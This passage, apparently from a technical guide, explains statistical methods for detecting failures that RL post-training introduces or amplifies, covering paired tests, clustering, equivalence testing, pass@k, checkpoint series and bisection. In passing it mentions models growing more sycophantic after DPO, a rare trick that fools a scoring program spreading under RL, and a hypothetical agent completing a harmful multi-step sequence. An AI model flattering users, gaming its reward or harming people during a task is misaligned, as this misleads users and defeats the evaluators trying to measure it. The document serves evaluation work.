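Pairing and averaging work well together because pairing removes most of the variation in difficulty, and averaging then reduces what remains, which is mostly prediction noise. Wang found this pattern on most of the benchmarks studied, and expects larger gains when the two models are closely related, as they are before and after RL. In one example, Wang compared two training runs that had started from the same checkpoint on 500 software tasks. The difference was 1.7 standard errors with one response per task, and 3.5 after averaging each task's results over five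 consecutive checkpoints. The second figure describes a stretch of training rather than any single checkpoint.

For scoring a single system on code, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) recommends the opposite, which is to run each problem two or three times and use the remaining compute for more problems. Differences in problem difficulty add a lot of data noise to a single system's score. The paper leaves open whether the advice holds at higher temperatures. For a paired comparison, an evaluator can estimate D and P from a small pilot and see which is larger.

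The evaluator should average the scores for each question before calculating the standard error across questions. This avoids counting repeated responses as separate questions.

Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for averaging. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions where the model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 100%. At temperature zero, the model always passes the questions where that chance was above half and fails the rest. This removes the prediction noise but triples the variance between questions. The evaluator would also measure the model at a temperature that users may never encounter.

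### Fixed items or a sample?

Sometimes the items in a test are the only ones that matter, as when they are the critical requests that a product must handle correctly. More often they stand in for a much larger set of possible requests. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, calls performance on the fixed items "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the larger set "generalized accuracy". Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

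Suppose we know each model's exact pass rate on each of 100 items, and that RL turned six certain passes into certain failures and four certain failures into certain passes. The net loss on these items is exactly 2 percentage points, but a six-to-four split is very weak evidence of a loss on other items, with a p-value of about 0.75.

In the formula above, D drops out if the items are fixed. In our example of 1,000 items, the total variance was about 0.11. If 0.02 of that is data variance and 0.09 is prediction variance (an invented split), the standard errors are:

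| Responses per item from each model | For these 1,000 items only | For the wider set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 points | 1.05 points |
| 10 | 0.30 points | 0.54 points |
| 50 | 0.13 points | 0.47 points |

Going from 10 to 50 responses more than halves the uncertainty about these items, but barely helps with the wider set.

Researchers disagree about which case is typical. Wang thinks the specific questions are rarely all that matters, and gives a driving test with published questions as an exception. In *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, Ye (2026) treats a comparison of two models on the same problems as a question about a fixed set, but notes that questions such as whether RL narrows the range of problems a model can solve are usually about a wider population. The choice should depend on what the evaluator claims.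 "RL introduced failures on these 40 safety prompts" is about a fixed set, while "RL made the model more sycophantic" is about a wider population.

Neither standard error includes variation between training runs, so a small p-value shows only that two checkpoints differ. *CodeLift* (2026), which trained each of its main coding models once, notes that its intervals hold the trained models fixed.

### Related items

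The calculations so far assume that each item is independent evidence about the wider set. That assumption fails if several items share a passage, a template or a codebase, because RL may affect all of them together. Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error. For a paired comparison, the evaluator subtracts the average change from each item's change and adds up the results within each cluster. The evaluator then squares each cluster's total, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of items. Differences from the average that go in the same direction within a cluster add up, which makes the standard error larger.

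Using real results for single models, Miller found that accounting for clustering multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. The factor was 1.88 on MGSM, which has the same problems in several languages, and 1.10 on another reading test.

We can roughly predict the effect by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per cluster and ρ is the correlation within clusters. Suppose our 1,000 items are 10 versions each of 100 templates, and the correlation between changes within a template is 0.2. The variance is then 2.8 times as large, the standard error rises from 1.05 to about 1.75 points, and the p-value for the 3-point loss rises from below 0.01 to about 0.09. The McNemar p-value of 0.006 would be too small for the same reason.

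*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect on GSM-Symbolic, which contains many versions of each school math problem, all made from one template. One model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when they came from only 10 templates. The correlation between results on problems from the same template was about 0.74. It could be much lower for changes between two checkpoints, because a template that is hard both before and after RL contributes nothing to the difference.

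Clustered methods need a reasonable number of clusters. With 10 templates, the 95% intervals Qiu made by resampling whole clusters contained the true score only 85% of the time. This fell to 53% for 40 software tasks from two code repositories, and to 0% for 40 tasks from one repository, since a single repository gives no information about how repositories differ. To fix this, Qiu estimates the correlation from earlier results on the same benchmark. Public results from 10 earlier systems were enough to predict the extra spread for a typical new system to within 3%, provided the tasks came from at least two repositories.

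### Several checkpoints or benchmarks at once

An evaluator may have several checkpoints to compare, such as the models after SFT, DPO and RL, and each extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs at the 5% level produced at least one false difference in 19% of simulations.

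The paper proposes one model for all the scores:

score = overall average + model effect + item effect + remaining noise

The item effect accounts for difficulty that all the models share, as pairing does. The evaluator first runs a single test of whether the models differ at all. If the result is significant, they compare the models in pairs and correct for the number of comparisons. In simulations, the first test gave false alarms about 5% of the time. Mandujano Reyes applied this method to six models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three did after it. With only two models, the method gives the same result as the ordinary paired test.

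If the items come in clusters, the paper adds an effect for each cluster while keeping the effect for each item. Leaving out the item effect raised the standard error of a difference from 1.30 to 1.57 points, because it discarded the benefit of pairing. However, the cluster effect is the same for every model, so it cancels when we subtract one model's score from another's. If RL lowers scores in some subjects and raises them in others, the standard error will still be too small. The evaluator can fix this by letting each model's effect vary between clusters, or by using Miller's paired clustered formula.

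The correction for multiple comparisons should cover every comparison the evaluator made, including those left out of the write-up. Comparing five RL checkpoints with the pre-RL checkpoint takes five tests, not the 15 needed to compare all six models with each other.

For evaluations with several benchmarks, *When LLMs get significantly worse* suggests pooling all the items to detect widespread harm, and testing the largest standardized drop to detect harm on one benchmark. One compressed model lost only 0.11 points overall, and the pooled test gave a p-value of 0.21, but the test of its largest drop gave 0.014. RL on mathematics could easily cause similar localized harm.

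### How many items are enough?

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. For 80% power at the usual 5% level, the number of items needed is about

n = 7.85 × (variance of the per-item difference) / (difference to detect)²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². With 11% churn, as in our example, detecting a 3-point loss takes about 950 items and a 1-point loss about 8,600. With 40% churn, the 3-point loss takes about 3,500. An evaluator therefore needs an estimate of churn, from a pilot or an earlier checkpoint, before deciding how many items to use.

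Miller calculates in a worked example that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and suggests that new tests should contain at least 1,000. But the example mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9 for the difference. Its two variances of 1/12 and covariance of 1/24 give 1/12, so the answer should be about 727. The calculation also leaves out prediction noise. If the questions' difficulty is spread evenly and each model gives one sampled answer per question, the requirement rises to about 3,600. With ten answers each, it is about 1,000.

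*When LLMs get significantly worse* recommends saving money by dropping items whose outcome is unlikely to change. Of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro, 5,604 had the same outcome in all ten runs of the original model. The remaining questions included 86% of the changes caused by one form of compression and 89% of those caused by another. Dropping items this way is risky for studying RL, which can change a model much more than compression does. The dropped items would include those the earlier model always passes, where an introduced failure would appear.

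### Showing that a stage did no harm

A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that RL left a model's reliability intact, because a small test may miss even a serious loss. With 1,000 items and 11% churn, the test would miss a real 2-point loss about half the time.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that the two models perform about the same. The evaluator first declares a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then run two one-sided tests to rule out a loss or a gain larger than that margin. This amounts to checking that a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin.

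On a 1,000-item evaluation with an equivalence margin of 2 points, 52 new failures and 50 fixes lower accuracy by 0.2 points. The 90% interval runs from −1.9 to +1.5, which is within the margin, so the models count as equivalent. With 200 of each, accuracy doesn't change, but the interval runs from −3.3 to +3.3, which is too wide to show equivalence. McNemar's test would be far from significant in both cases.

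Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had declared a margin in advance. For one pair of models with 17.66% churn and a 2-point margin, Singh calculates that such a claim needs 2,730 items for 80% power if the true difference is zero. But the formula accounts for the estimate missing the margin on only one side, so a two-sided equivalence test would have about 60% power with 2,730 items and would need about 3,800 for 80%. Singh's figure is right for the one-sided claim that the later model is no more than 2 points worse, which is enough for a claim of no harm.

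The result depends heavily on the margin. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models' scores on English and Korean puzzles with a margin of 10 points. McNemar's test found significant differences for four models, yet all four passed the equivalence test because the differences were under 5 points. A 10-point margin may be reasonable for puzzles, but it would be far too wide for dangerous medical advice. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids choosing a margin by reporting the smallest one the data support. In the example with 200 new failures and 200 fixes, that would be 3.3 points.

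A larger test can establish equivalence on average even when many individual items have changed. If 10,000 items produced 2,000 new failures and 2,000 fixes, the 90% interval for the difference would be zero plus or minus about 1 point, well within a 2-point margin. Claiming that RL introduced no new failures would also require showing that churn was no higher than in a self-comparison.

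## Checking whether the earlier model could already behave this way

Evaluators can mistake an inherited failure for a new one if they don't sample the earlier model enough to see it. They can also assume a failure is inherited because both models failed the same item, when the models failed in different ways. Evaluators can't detect either mistake from failure counts alone, so they need to search harder for the failure in the earlier model and read both models' outputs.

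### When the earlier model never fails

Suppose the post-RL model gives dangerous advice in response to a prompt 0.5% of the time, and the pre-RL checkpoint never does so in 300 samples. If the checkpoint's true failure rate is f, it will produce no failures in n independent samples with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives the usual 95% upper bound:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

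If 300 samples from the earlier checkpoint contain no failures, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%, so it could still be failing twice as often as the later model, which fails 0.5% of the time. Ruling out a rate of 0.5% at the same confidence level requires about 600 samples without a failure, and ruling out 0.1% requires about 3,000.

If the later model fails 30% of the time, 300 samples are plenty, because the increase over the earlier model's failure rate is then at least 97% of the later rate.

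Sampling one response to each of 300 prompts bounds only the average failure rate over similar prompts. The earlier model could fail 30% of the time on any one of those prompts and still pass the single attempt. If the grader catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles from 1% to 2%.

### Sampling many times

Researchers who study abilities often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. An evaluator looking for a failure can use the same measure by counting an attempt as a hit if the model shows the failure. A behavior with rate f appears at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ:

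| Rate per attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 15% | 92% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% | 64% |

A single batch of k attempts gives a noisy estimate, so researchers usually draw a larger number n and average over every possible batch of k. If c of the n attempts are hits, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

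where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With 2 hits in 512 samples, pass@256 is about 75%.

Sampling many attempts also produces more matches by chance. A model that guesses at random among four options will pick any particular wrong option at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time, which doesn't show that it shares the later model's misconception. Correct answers can also be lucky, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind them. Of 25 problems among the hardest in GSM8K that their base model ever solved, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning.

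### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Yue and colleagues started a long dispute by comparing pass@k before and after RL. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a science and mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The problems that an RL-trained model could solve were almost a subset of those its base model could solve. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes existing solutions more frequent but doesn't create new ones.

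One objection is that the base model may lead at large k only because its answers are more varied. A model could learn something from RL and still score lower because its answers are too similar to each other. Yue and colleagues partly tested this by raising the RL-trained model's temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's. The RL-trained model's pass@k improved slightly, but the base model's was still higher.

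Other researchers report that RL can take a model beyond its base under the right conditions. Tu and colleagues describe ProRL, which prolongs training and adds a drift penalty and periodic resets. It reportedly reached solutions that sampling the base model did not. The gains were largest where the base model had struggled. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can have the same effect.

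Whether RL adds a new ability may depend on what the model learned beforehand. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) invented biographies so that no model could have seen the facts in pretraining. Their questions combined facts memorized in training with facts given in the prompt. One model learned each skill separately through supervised fine-tuning, then practiced the combined questions with RL. It still outperformed its pre-RL checkpoint when each had 512 attempts. Another model had trained on combined questions before RL, and its pre-RL checkpoint caught up by 32 attempts. Cheng and colleagues take the lasting gap in the first model as evidence of a new ability. That is plausible, but a checkpoint that never produces a solution in 512 samples could still have a success rate of up to 0.6%.

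*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) complicates both positions. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base with RL and tested it on 120 AIME problems. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 10.3% to 19.8%, but pass@256 was 61.6% before RL and 61.4% after it. They then had the base model write the answers, but used the RL-trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions. This hybrid recovered 90.5% of the single-attempt gain, and its pass@256 was 67.5%, significantly above the RL-trained model's. RL had evidently taught the model useful choices that its own pass@256 did not reflect. Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove RL created new solutions, because no finite number of attempts reveals everything a model can write.

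The baseline matters here as well. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested models on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. In one training run, pass@256 was 22.8% for the base model, 59.6% after 50 steps of RL and 38.5% after 275. By step 275, RL had expanded what the model could solve relative to the base model but shrunk it relative to step 50. Zhou and Li use step 50 as their baseline because fewer than 3% of the base model's outputs were in a valid format. That is reasonable, but it leaves open how much of the early rise came from better formatting and how much from greater ability.

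On balance, the evidence suggests that ordinary RL on mathematics mostly increases how often a model produces solutions it could already find. The reports of new abilities come from experiments with longer training, different rewards, or starting models that had the necessary skills but had not combined them.

### What the dispute implies for failures

These studies count correct answers, which the reward directly favors. A failure could spread the same way if the reward favors it, for example when a rare trick fools the scoring program. If RL mostly amplifies existing behaviors, many failures that look new after RL should already be present at low rates before it. An evaluator should therefore expect more amplified failures than introduced ones, and focus on measuring how rare those failures were before RL.

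RL can also make a rare success disappear. Yue and colleagues found that the number of problems their model never solved rose after RL, even as its average accuracy improved. If a model solved such a problem 5% of the time before RL, its failure rate rose from 95% to nearly 100%. RL amplified the failure, but the increase is only about 5% of the later rate.

A failure should not count as inherited just because the base model could possibly produce it, since by that standard RL could never introduce a failure. A language model gives every token a nonzero probability, so it could in principle write anything unless the sampling settings cut off unlikely tokens. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even choosing tokens at random would produce a correct solution given astronomically many attempts.

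The standard is too weak even at realistic numbers of attempts. Suppose a failure occurs 1% of the time before RL and 60% of the time after it. With 256 attempts, it will very probably appear at least once in both models, so comparing pass@256 would show little change even though RL made the failure 60 times more common.

The problem is even clearer with failures that take many steps. Suppose an agent does harm only if it takes 20 wrong steps in a row, and the pre-RL checkpoint takes each one with 50% probability. It will complete the sequence about once in a million attempts. If RL raises the probability of each step to 98%, the later model will complete it 67% of the time. The complete failure is then new for practical purposes, even though each step was common before RL.

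The evaluator therefore needs to decide in advance what failure rate counts as practically zero, based on how people will use the model. For a product that handles 10,000 relevant requests a day, a rate of one in 10,000 means one failure a day, while one in a million means one every 100 days. If the upper bound on the earlier model's rate is below the chosen threshold, the evaluator can reasonably call the failure introduced and report the bound alongside the label. To call it inherited, they need to show that the rates before and after RL are similar, which takes more than a single example from the earlier model.

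### Failing the same item in a different way

Suppose a model fails a question 80% of the time both before and after RL. Before RL, 78% of its answers contain an arithmetic error and 2% an invented fact. After RL, 20% contain an arithmetic error and 60% an invented fact. RL has made invented facts 30 times more common without changing the overall failure rate. Measuring a separate failure rate for each kind of error would reveal this change.

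Cheng and colleagues did something similar with the questions their models got wrong both before and after RL. Each question required a known chain of facts, so they could compare the model's reasoning with the correct chain and find the first wrong step. They recorded whether the model had misused the prompt or failed to recall a memorized fact, and how far along the chain the error came:

| Training | Prompt errors | Recall errors | Position of first error |
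|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on separate skills | 86% | 14% | 18.5% |
| The same, then RL | 30% | 70% | 71.8% |
| SFT on combined questions | 90% | 10% | 54.5% |
| The same, then RL | 86% | 14% | 45.0% |

For the model that learned the skills separately, RL changed most of the errors from misusing the prompt to failing to recall a fact. For the other model, RL changed little.

However, RL may not have caused the recall errors. The earlier model usually went wrong near the start, so it rarely reached the step where the later model fails. A separate result suggests that recall was already weak. After supervised fine-tuning on recall questions, a model correctly answered 94% of those that followed familiar patterns but only 3.7% of those that involved a type of relationship missing from its training questions. An evaluator could test whether the weakness came before RL by giving the earlier model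 the correct early steps. If it fails at the same point as the later model, RL exposed the weakness by fixing the earlier errors.

Most real tasks don't come with a known chain of steps. *HybridResearcher* (2026), which studies agents that search both web pages and databases, instead tracks where the text of the correct answer and of an intermediate fact needed to reach it appears in each run. This shows whether the search ever returned the answer, whether the agent mentioned it in its reasoning and whether the agent submitted something else. On 120 hard questions, 50.8% of the base model's runs ended without any answer, which is a different failure from finding the right answer and not using it.

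Language models can also sort the errors. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 agents described each of the base model's failures in a phrase and grouped the phrases into categories. Other agents then sorted the failures again without seeing the original labels. The two sets of labels matched on 29 of 30 tool-use tasks, 23 of 30 software tasks, and every task in the remaining groups. RL had fixed all of these tasks, but the method would work equally well on tasks the model failed both before and after RL. Because both rounds used the same model and the same categories, the agreement shows that the labeling is consistent but doesn't establish that the categories are right.

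Reclassifying double failures can change the share of failures that look new. In the invented test of 1,000 items from earlier, the later model failed 280 items. The earlier model also failed 180 of these, and the other 100 were new failures. If the two models turn out to have made different kinds of error on 60 of the 180, the share of later failures that look new rises from 36% to 57%. Some of these differences will be due to chance, because a model that can fail an item in two ways can switch between them from one run to the next. A self-comparison shows how often that happens.

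### Scoring one model on the other's text

An evaluator can feed the later model's failed answer to the earlier model and record the probability it gives each token, given everything before that token. If these probabilities are high, the earlier model probably had the same tendency. This test doesn't require the earlier model to produce the failure by itself.

Perplexity summarizes these probabilities in one number. It is the exponential of the average of −log p, where p is the probability of each token, so a lower value means that the model finds the text more predictable. Yue and colleagues took 16 responses from an RL-trained model to each of two AIME problems and scored them with the base model. The perplexities matched the lower end of those for the base model's own responses, which they took as evidence that the base model could already have written them.

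Two problems are a very small sample, and an average can hide the tokens that matter. Suppose the base model gives 990 tokens of a response a probability of 90% each and the other ten a probability of 0.1% each. The perplexity is 1.19, only slightly above the 1.11 it would be if all 1,000 tokens had a probability of 90%, yet the base model has only a 10⁻³⁰ chance of making those ten choices. A response that repeats much of the question would also have low perplexity, whatever the quality of its reasoning.

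Comparing the models token by token is more informative. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two RL-trained versions on text the trained versions had written. One version's predictions were nearly identical to the base model's at more than 83% of token positions, and the other's at more than 98%. Where the predictions differed substantially, the trained model's top-ranked token was usually among the base model's top three.

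The study then swapped tokens to see which differences mattered. Replacing about 29 tokens per response with the base model's choices cut one trained model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 25.5% to below 8.3%, roughly the base model's level. Inserting about 38 of the trained model's tokens into the base model's responses raised its accuracy from 8.2% to over 25%. An evaluator could use the same swaps to check whether the earlier model's choices at a few positions prevent a failure.

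A model can express the same failure in many ways, so the probability of one text doesn't measure the failure rate. The earlier model may also assign the text a low probability because of its format or style, so the advice on how to prompt base models fairly applies here.

### Letting the earlier model finish the answer

Another test is to cut off the later model's failed answer just before the first mistake and have both models finish it many times. If both usually make the mistake, they differ mainly in how often they reach that point. If only the later model makes it, RL changed how the model continues from there.

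Zhou and Li write the probability of solving a puzzle in a particular way as the product of two parts:

P(solve by this route) = P(start this route) × P(finish correctly, having started it)

The same formula works for failures. Suppose the earlier model takes a bad route 1% of the time and the later model 60%, and each fails 90% of the time after taking it. The rate of failures from that route rises from 0.9% to 54%, entirely because the later model takes it more often.

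Zhou and Li found this kind of change in solutions that seemed to vanish during RL. Late in one training run, the model rarely began certain valid solutions and completed them in only 1.8% of attempts. When they supplied just the first number and operation, the completion rate rose to 21.2%. In the second run, the same hint raised the rate from 10.4% to 18.8%. The models could still carry out many of these solutions but had mostly stopped starting them. A failure that seems to have disappeared after RL could likewise return if a user's prompt supplies the first step.

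The researchers kept the supplied text short and wrote it with a puzzle-solving program, because a longer passage from a model might give away the rest of the solution. Text taken from the later model can also affect the result. If it contains a false assumption, the earlier model may fail only because it continues from that assumption. A useful control is to have the earlier model also continue from a neutral opening of similar length.

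The change is sometimes spread through the answer. Zhang and colleagues' RL-trained model usually began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin with that word recovered 35% of the accuracy gain. Using the trained model's choices later in the answer added another 56%. An evaluator should therefore cut the answer at several points.

### Signals that predict new failures

These checks take time, so it would help to know which items to examine. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested whether measurements of the two models could predict new failures across six benchmarks and six updates, such as Qwen2 to Qwen2.5. These are updates between released versions, so they don't isolate RL. Sheng and Lu treat the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3 separately because the jump was so large.

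The signals included each model's confidence in its answer and several measures of how much the models' predictions differed. One of these, likelihood drift, scores both models on the same text and compares the probabilities. Sheng and Lu measured each signal by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen new failure above a randomly chosen item that both models passed, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The table gives the range over the other five updates:

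| Benchmark | Low confidence, old model | Low confidence, new model | Likelihood drift on new model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 0.74–0.84 | 0.82–0.85 | not used |
| GPQA (multiple choice) | 0.65–0.75 | 0.66–0.75 | not used |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.54–0.68 | 0.62–0.78 | 0.51–0.65 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 0.55–0.70 | 0.57–0.68 | 0.54–0.62 |
| HumanEval (code) | 0.44–0.64 | 0.61–0.81 | 0.54–0.80 |
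| MBPP (code) | 0.48–0.70 | 0.62–0.81 | 0.59–0.75 |

No signal worked best everywhere. The new model's confidence was the best signal on multiple-choice questions and was usually enough on its own on GSM8K. Comparing the two models added information most often on code and harder mathematics, but which comparison helped depended on the update. Combining signals rarely did better than using the best one.

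Sheng and Lu used one greedy answer per item, so some of the new failures may be chance flips. Chance flips could partly explain the good results for confidence, since nearly tied answers flip most easily. The code results are also uncertain because each update produced only 10 to 17 new failures on HumanEval.

The signals can still help an evaluator decide which items to sample more heavily, but they are too weak to replace sampling. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, in only one of the three cases they highlight, because it also lost answers that only the new model got right.

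## Finding the training stage at which a failure appears

Comparing two checkpoints can show that a failure became more common between them, but they may be several stages and thousands of training steps apart. To find where the change happened, an evaluator has to test checkpoints in between.

### Testing a series of checkpoints

The developer saves a copy of the model at the end of every stage and at regular intervals during RL. The evaluator runs the same items on each copy, under conditions fair to all of them, and plots the failure rate against training progress. A jump in the failure rate shows which stage or stretch of steps to investigate.

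Public checkpoints show that different failures change at different stages. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) tested five OLMo 2 checkpoints, each with 1 billion parameters, on game positions that came with a record of a move that had just failed. In the base model, the record raised the failed move's probability by a factor of about 1.7 per token. DPO reduced the factor to about 1.1, and RLVR hardly changed it. The failure came from pretraining, and DPO removed most of it.

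For another failure, the largest change came at SFT. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested how well the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 recalled information from its prompt. The base model failed 194 out of 400 times, compared with 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR.

Some failures are present at the first checkpoint tested and change little afterward. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) scored how well OLMo 3 distinguished sound statistics from fabricated ones, with zero meaning not at all. The score was 0.02 after SFT, 0.02 after DPO, and 0.06 after two rounds of RLVR. RL didn't introduce this weakness, but the first checkpoint tested came after SFT, so the weakness could have come from either SFT or pretraining.

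A jump at a stage doesn't show which part of the stage caused it. OLMo 3's sycophancy rose from 12% to 32% at the DPO stage, but *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that Tülu 3 became slightly less sycophantic at its own DPO stage. When the researchers repeated Tülu 3's DPO stage with the same prompts but responses from two other models, sycophancy more than doubled. Every run used DPO, so the data must have caused the difference.

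The evaluator also needs to know which checkpoint each stage started from. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) explains that SFT for OLMo 3 Instruct started from the SFT checkpoint of a sibling model, OLMo 3 Think. Comparing the base model with the Instruct SFT checkpoint therefore measures the combined effect of two rounds of SFT.

Changes within the RL stage can be gradual. *Decodable In-Context State* tested a version of OLMo 3 that went straight from the base model to RL on code, and found that the model's accuracy on a hard recall test fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps. It also trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the right answer from the model's internal activations. The probe's accuracy showed no clear trend, so the model may have kept the information but used it less, although the lack of a trend doesn't prove this.

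### Which items to follow

The choice of test items can by itself create a trend across checkpoints. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, collected instruction-following tasks that OLMo 3 Think failed after its first 1,000 steps of SFT. For each failure, they found the first wrong token and an alternative that would have corrected the answer, and measured how strongly the model preferred the wrong one. They then tracked the same tasks through later SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints.

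The preference for the wrong tokens weakened steadily. Tan and colleagues also estimated how much each part of the prompt contributed to this preference, and found that the contributions changed most in early SFT and only modestly during RLVR. The researchers suggest that SFT trains instruction following more directly than RLVR does, and that SFT had already corrected many of the failures before RLVR began.

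The choice of tasks may also have contributed. It included only cases where the early checkpoint strongly preferred the wrong token, so regression to the mean would probably weaken the average preference at almost any other checkpoint. The largest change came between steps 1,000 and 2,000, immediately after the checkpoint used for selection.

The sample also left out every task that the early checkpoint passed, so it could not reveal new failures from RLVR. Selecting tasks that the final model fails would create the opposite bias and make the earlier checkpoints look too good. To get a fair curve, an evaluator should choose tasks without looking at any checkpoint's results.

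### Bisection

Testing every checkpoint is often practical, but it can be expensive for agents that take hours on each task. Software developers can avoid testing every version of their code by using the bisect command in Git, the most widely used system for tracking code changes. The command runs a binary search for the change that introduced a bug.

Suppose the pre-RL checkpoint is good and the last of 64 checkpoints saved during RL is bad. The evaluator tests checkpoint 32. If it is bad, the failure first appeared in checkpoints 1–32, and if it is good, in 33–64. The evaluator then tests the middle of the remaining range and repeats. Each test halves the number of candidates, so six tests narrow 64 checkpoints to one.

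The search relies on every version before the change being good and every version from the change onward being bad, a condition that Gao, Wüst and colleagues (2026) state formally in *BISCEPTER*. It also relies on the test classifying each version correctly.

Testing the middle version is most efficient when every version is equally likely to have introduced the failure. In 8,172 bug reports from three large software projects, Gao and colleagues found that about half the bugs came from the most recent 0.69% of changes. They used this history to choose each test so that the bug was equally likely to fall on either side of it, which reduced the number of tests by about 26% on average. A developer with records of where past failures appeared could do the same, but with 64 checkpoints this would save only one or two tests.

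### Changes that cause a failure together

Bisection searches a chronological series of changes, so it can't separate two factors that were both present throughout a stage, such as a reward and a dataset.

*Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* (Zeller, 1999) presents delta debugging, which tests combinations of changes to find which ones cause a failure. A new release of the debugger GDB no longer worked with Zeller's own software, and 178,000 lines had changed since the previous release. Delta debugging found the one change responsible within a few hours.

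Delta debugging divides the changes into two halves and applies each half separately. If one half causes the failure, the search continues there. If neither does, the failure needs changes from both halves, which Zeller calls interference. The method then keeps one half in place while searching the other. In Zeller's example with eight changes, the program fails only when changes 3 and 6 are both present, and the method finds them in seven tests.

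A developer could in principle search the ingredients of an RL stage this way, but every test would require a new training run, whereas a programmer only has to rebuild the program. Some combinations may also be impossible to test. Zeller describes sets of code changes that don't produce a working program, and similarly, a model that skips SFT may never learn to give readable answers.

### Searching with an unreliable test

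Language models rarely satisfy the second condition, because their test results vary from run to run. If each test has a 10% chance of misclassifying a checkpoint, all six tests are correct only 53% of the time. One early mistake sends the search into the wrong half of the checkpoints, where it still returns a checkpoint, but the wrong one.

Taking more samples solves this when the change is large. Suppose the failure rate jumps from 5% to 30%. The evaluator collects 50 responses from each tested checkpoint and calls the checkpoint bad if at least eight are failures. Each classification is wrong less than 1% of the time, and the whole search succeeds more than 95% of the time. The search takes 300 responses, while testing all 64 checkpoints this way would take 3,200. For a jump from 20% to 25%, however, the same reliability takes about 1,600 responses per checkpoint.

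Google has the same problem with flaky tests. *Flake-Aware Culprit Finding* (Johnston and Nickell, 2021) points out that plain bisection is unreliable on such tests and that retrying every version takes many extra runs. It proposes a Bayesian search, which *Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (Henderson, Dorward and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail and evaluates.

The method gives each version a probability of having introduced the failure and reserves some probability that none did, in case the original failure happened by chance. It updates these probabilities after every test. A failed test makes it more likely that the tested version or an earlier one introduced the failure, but only slightly if the test often fails by chance. The method next tests a version that splits the probability roughly in half.

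Henderson and colleagues compared Bayesian search with plain bisection on 13,600 test failures, about 40% of which were flukes. When a failure had a real culprit, Bayesian search found it about 97.5% of the time and bisection about 96.1%. Bayesian search had a much larger advantage on flukes. The cases came from conclusions that Google's own Bayesian system had reached and Google had then checked with many reruns, which may favor the Bayesian method.

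The main lesson for an evaluator is to rerun the final checkpoint before searching for the cause of a failure. Google's system reruns flaky tests first because many of their failures are not caused by any code change.

Google's method can't be applied directly to a language model, because it assumes that broken code always fails the test. Under that assumption, a single pass rules out that version and every earlier one as the source of the failure, but a model that fails only some of the time can easily pass once.

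*Git Bayesect* (2026) describes a tool that drops this assumption and allows any failure rate before and after the change. One of its motivating examples is a machine-learning system whose pass rate on an evaluation has fallen from 95% to 75%.

Suppose the failure rate is 20% before the change and 80% after it, and each of four checkpoints has a 25% chance of being the first bad one. The evaluator tests the second checkpoint once and it fails. This result is four times as likely if the change came at the first or second checkpoint, so their probabilities rise to 40% each and the other two fall to 10% each. If a second attempt also fails, the probabilities become 47% and 3%. The tool then chooses the test with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty. It can also estimate the two failure rates during the search if the user doesn't know them.

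Even this tool assumes that the failure rate changes only once, from one constant value to another. RL alters a model a little at every step, so a failure may build up gradually instead of appearing at a single checkpoint. Testing five or six evenly spaced checkpoints first will usually show whether there is a jump to search for.

### A failure that came and went

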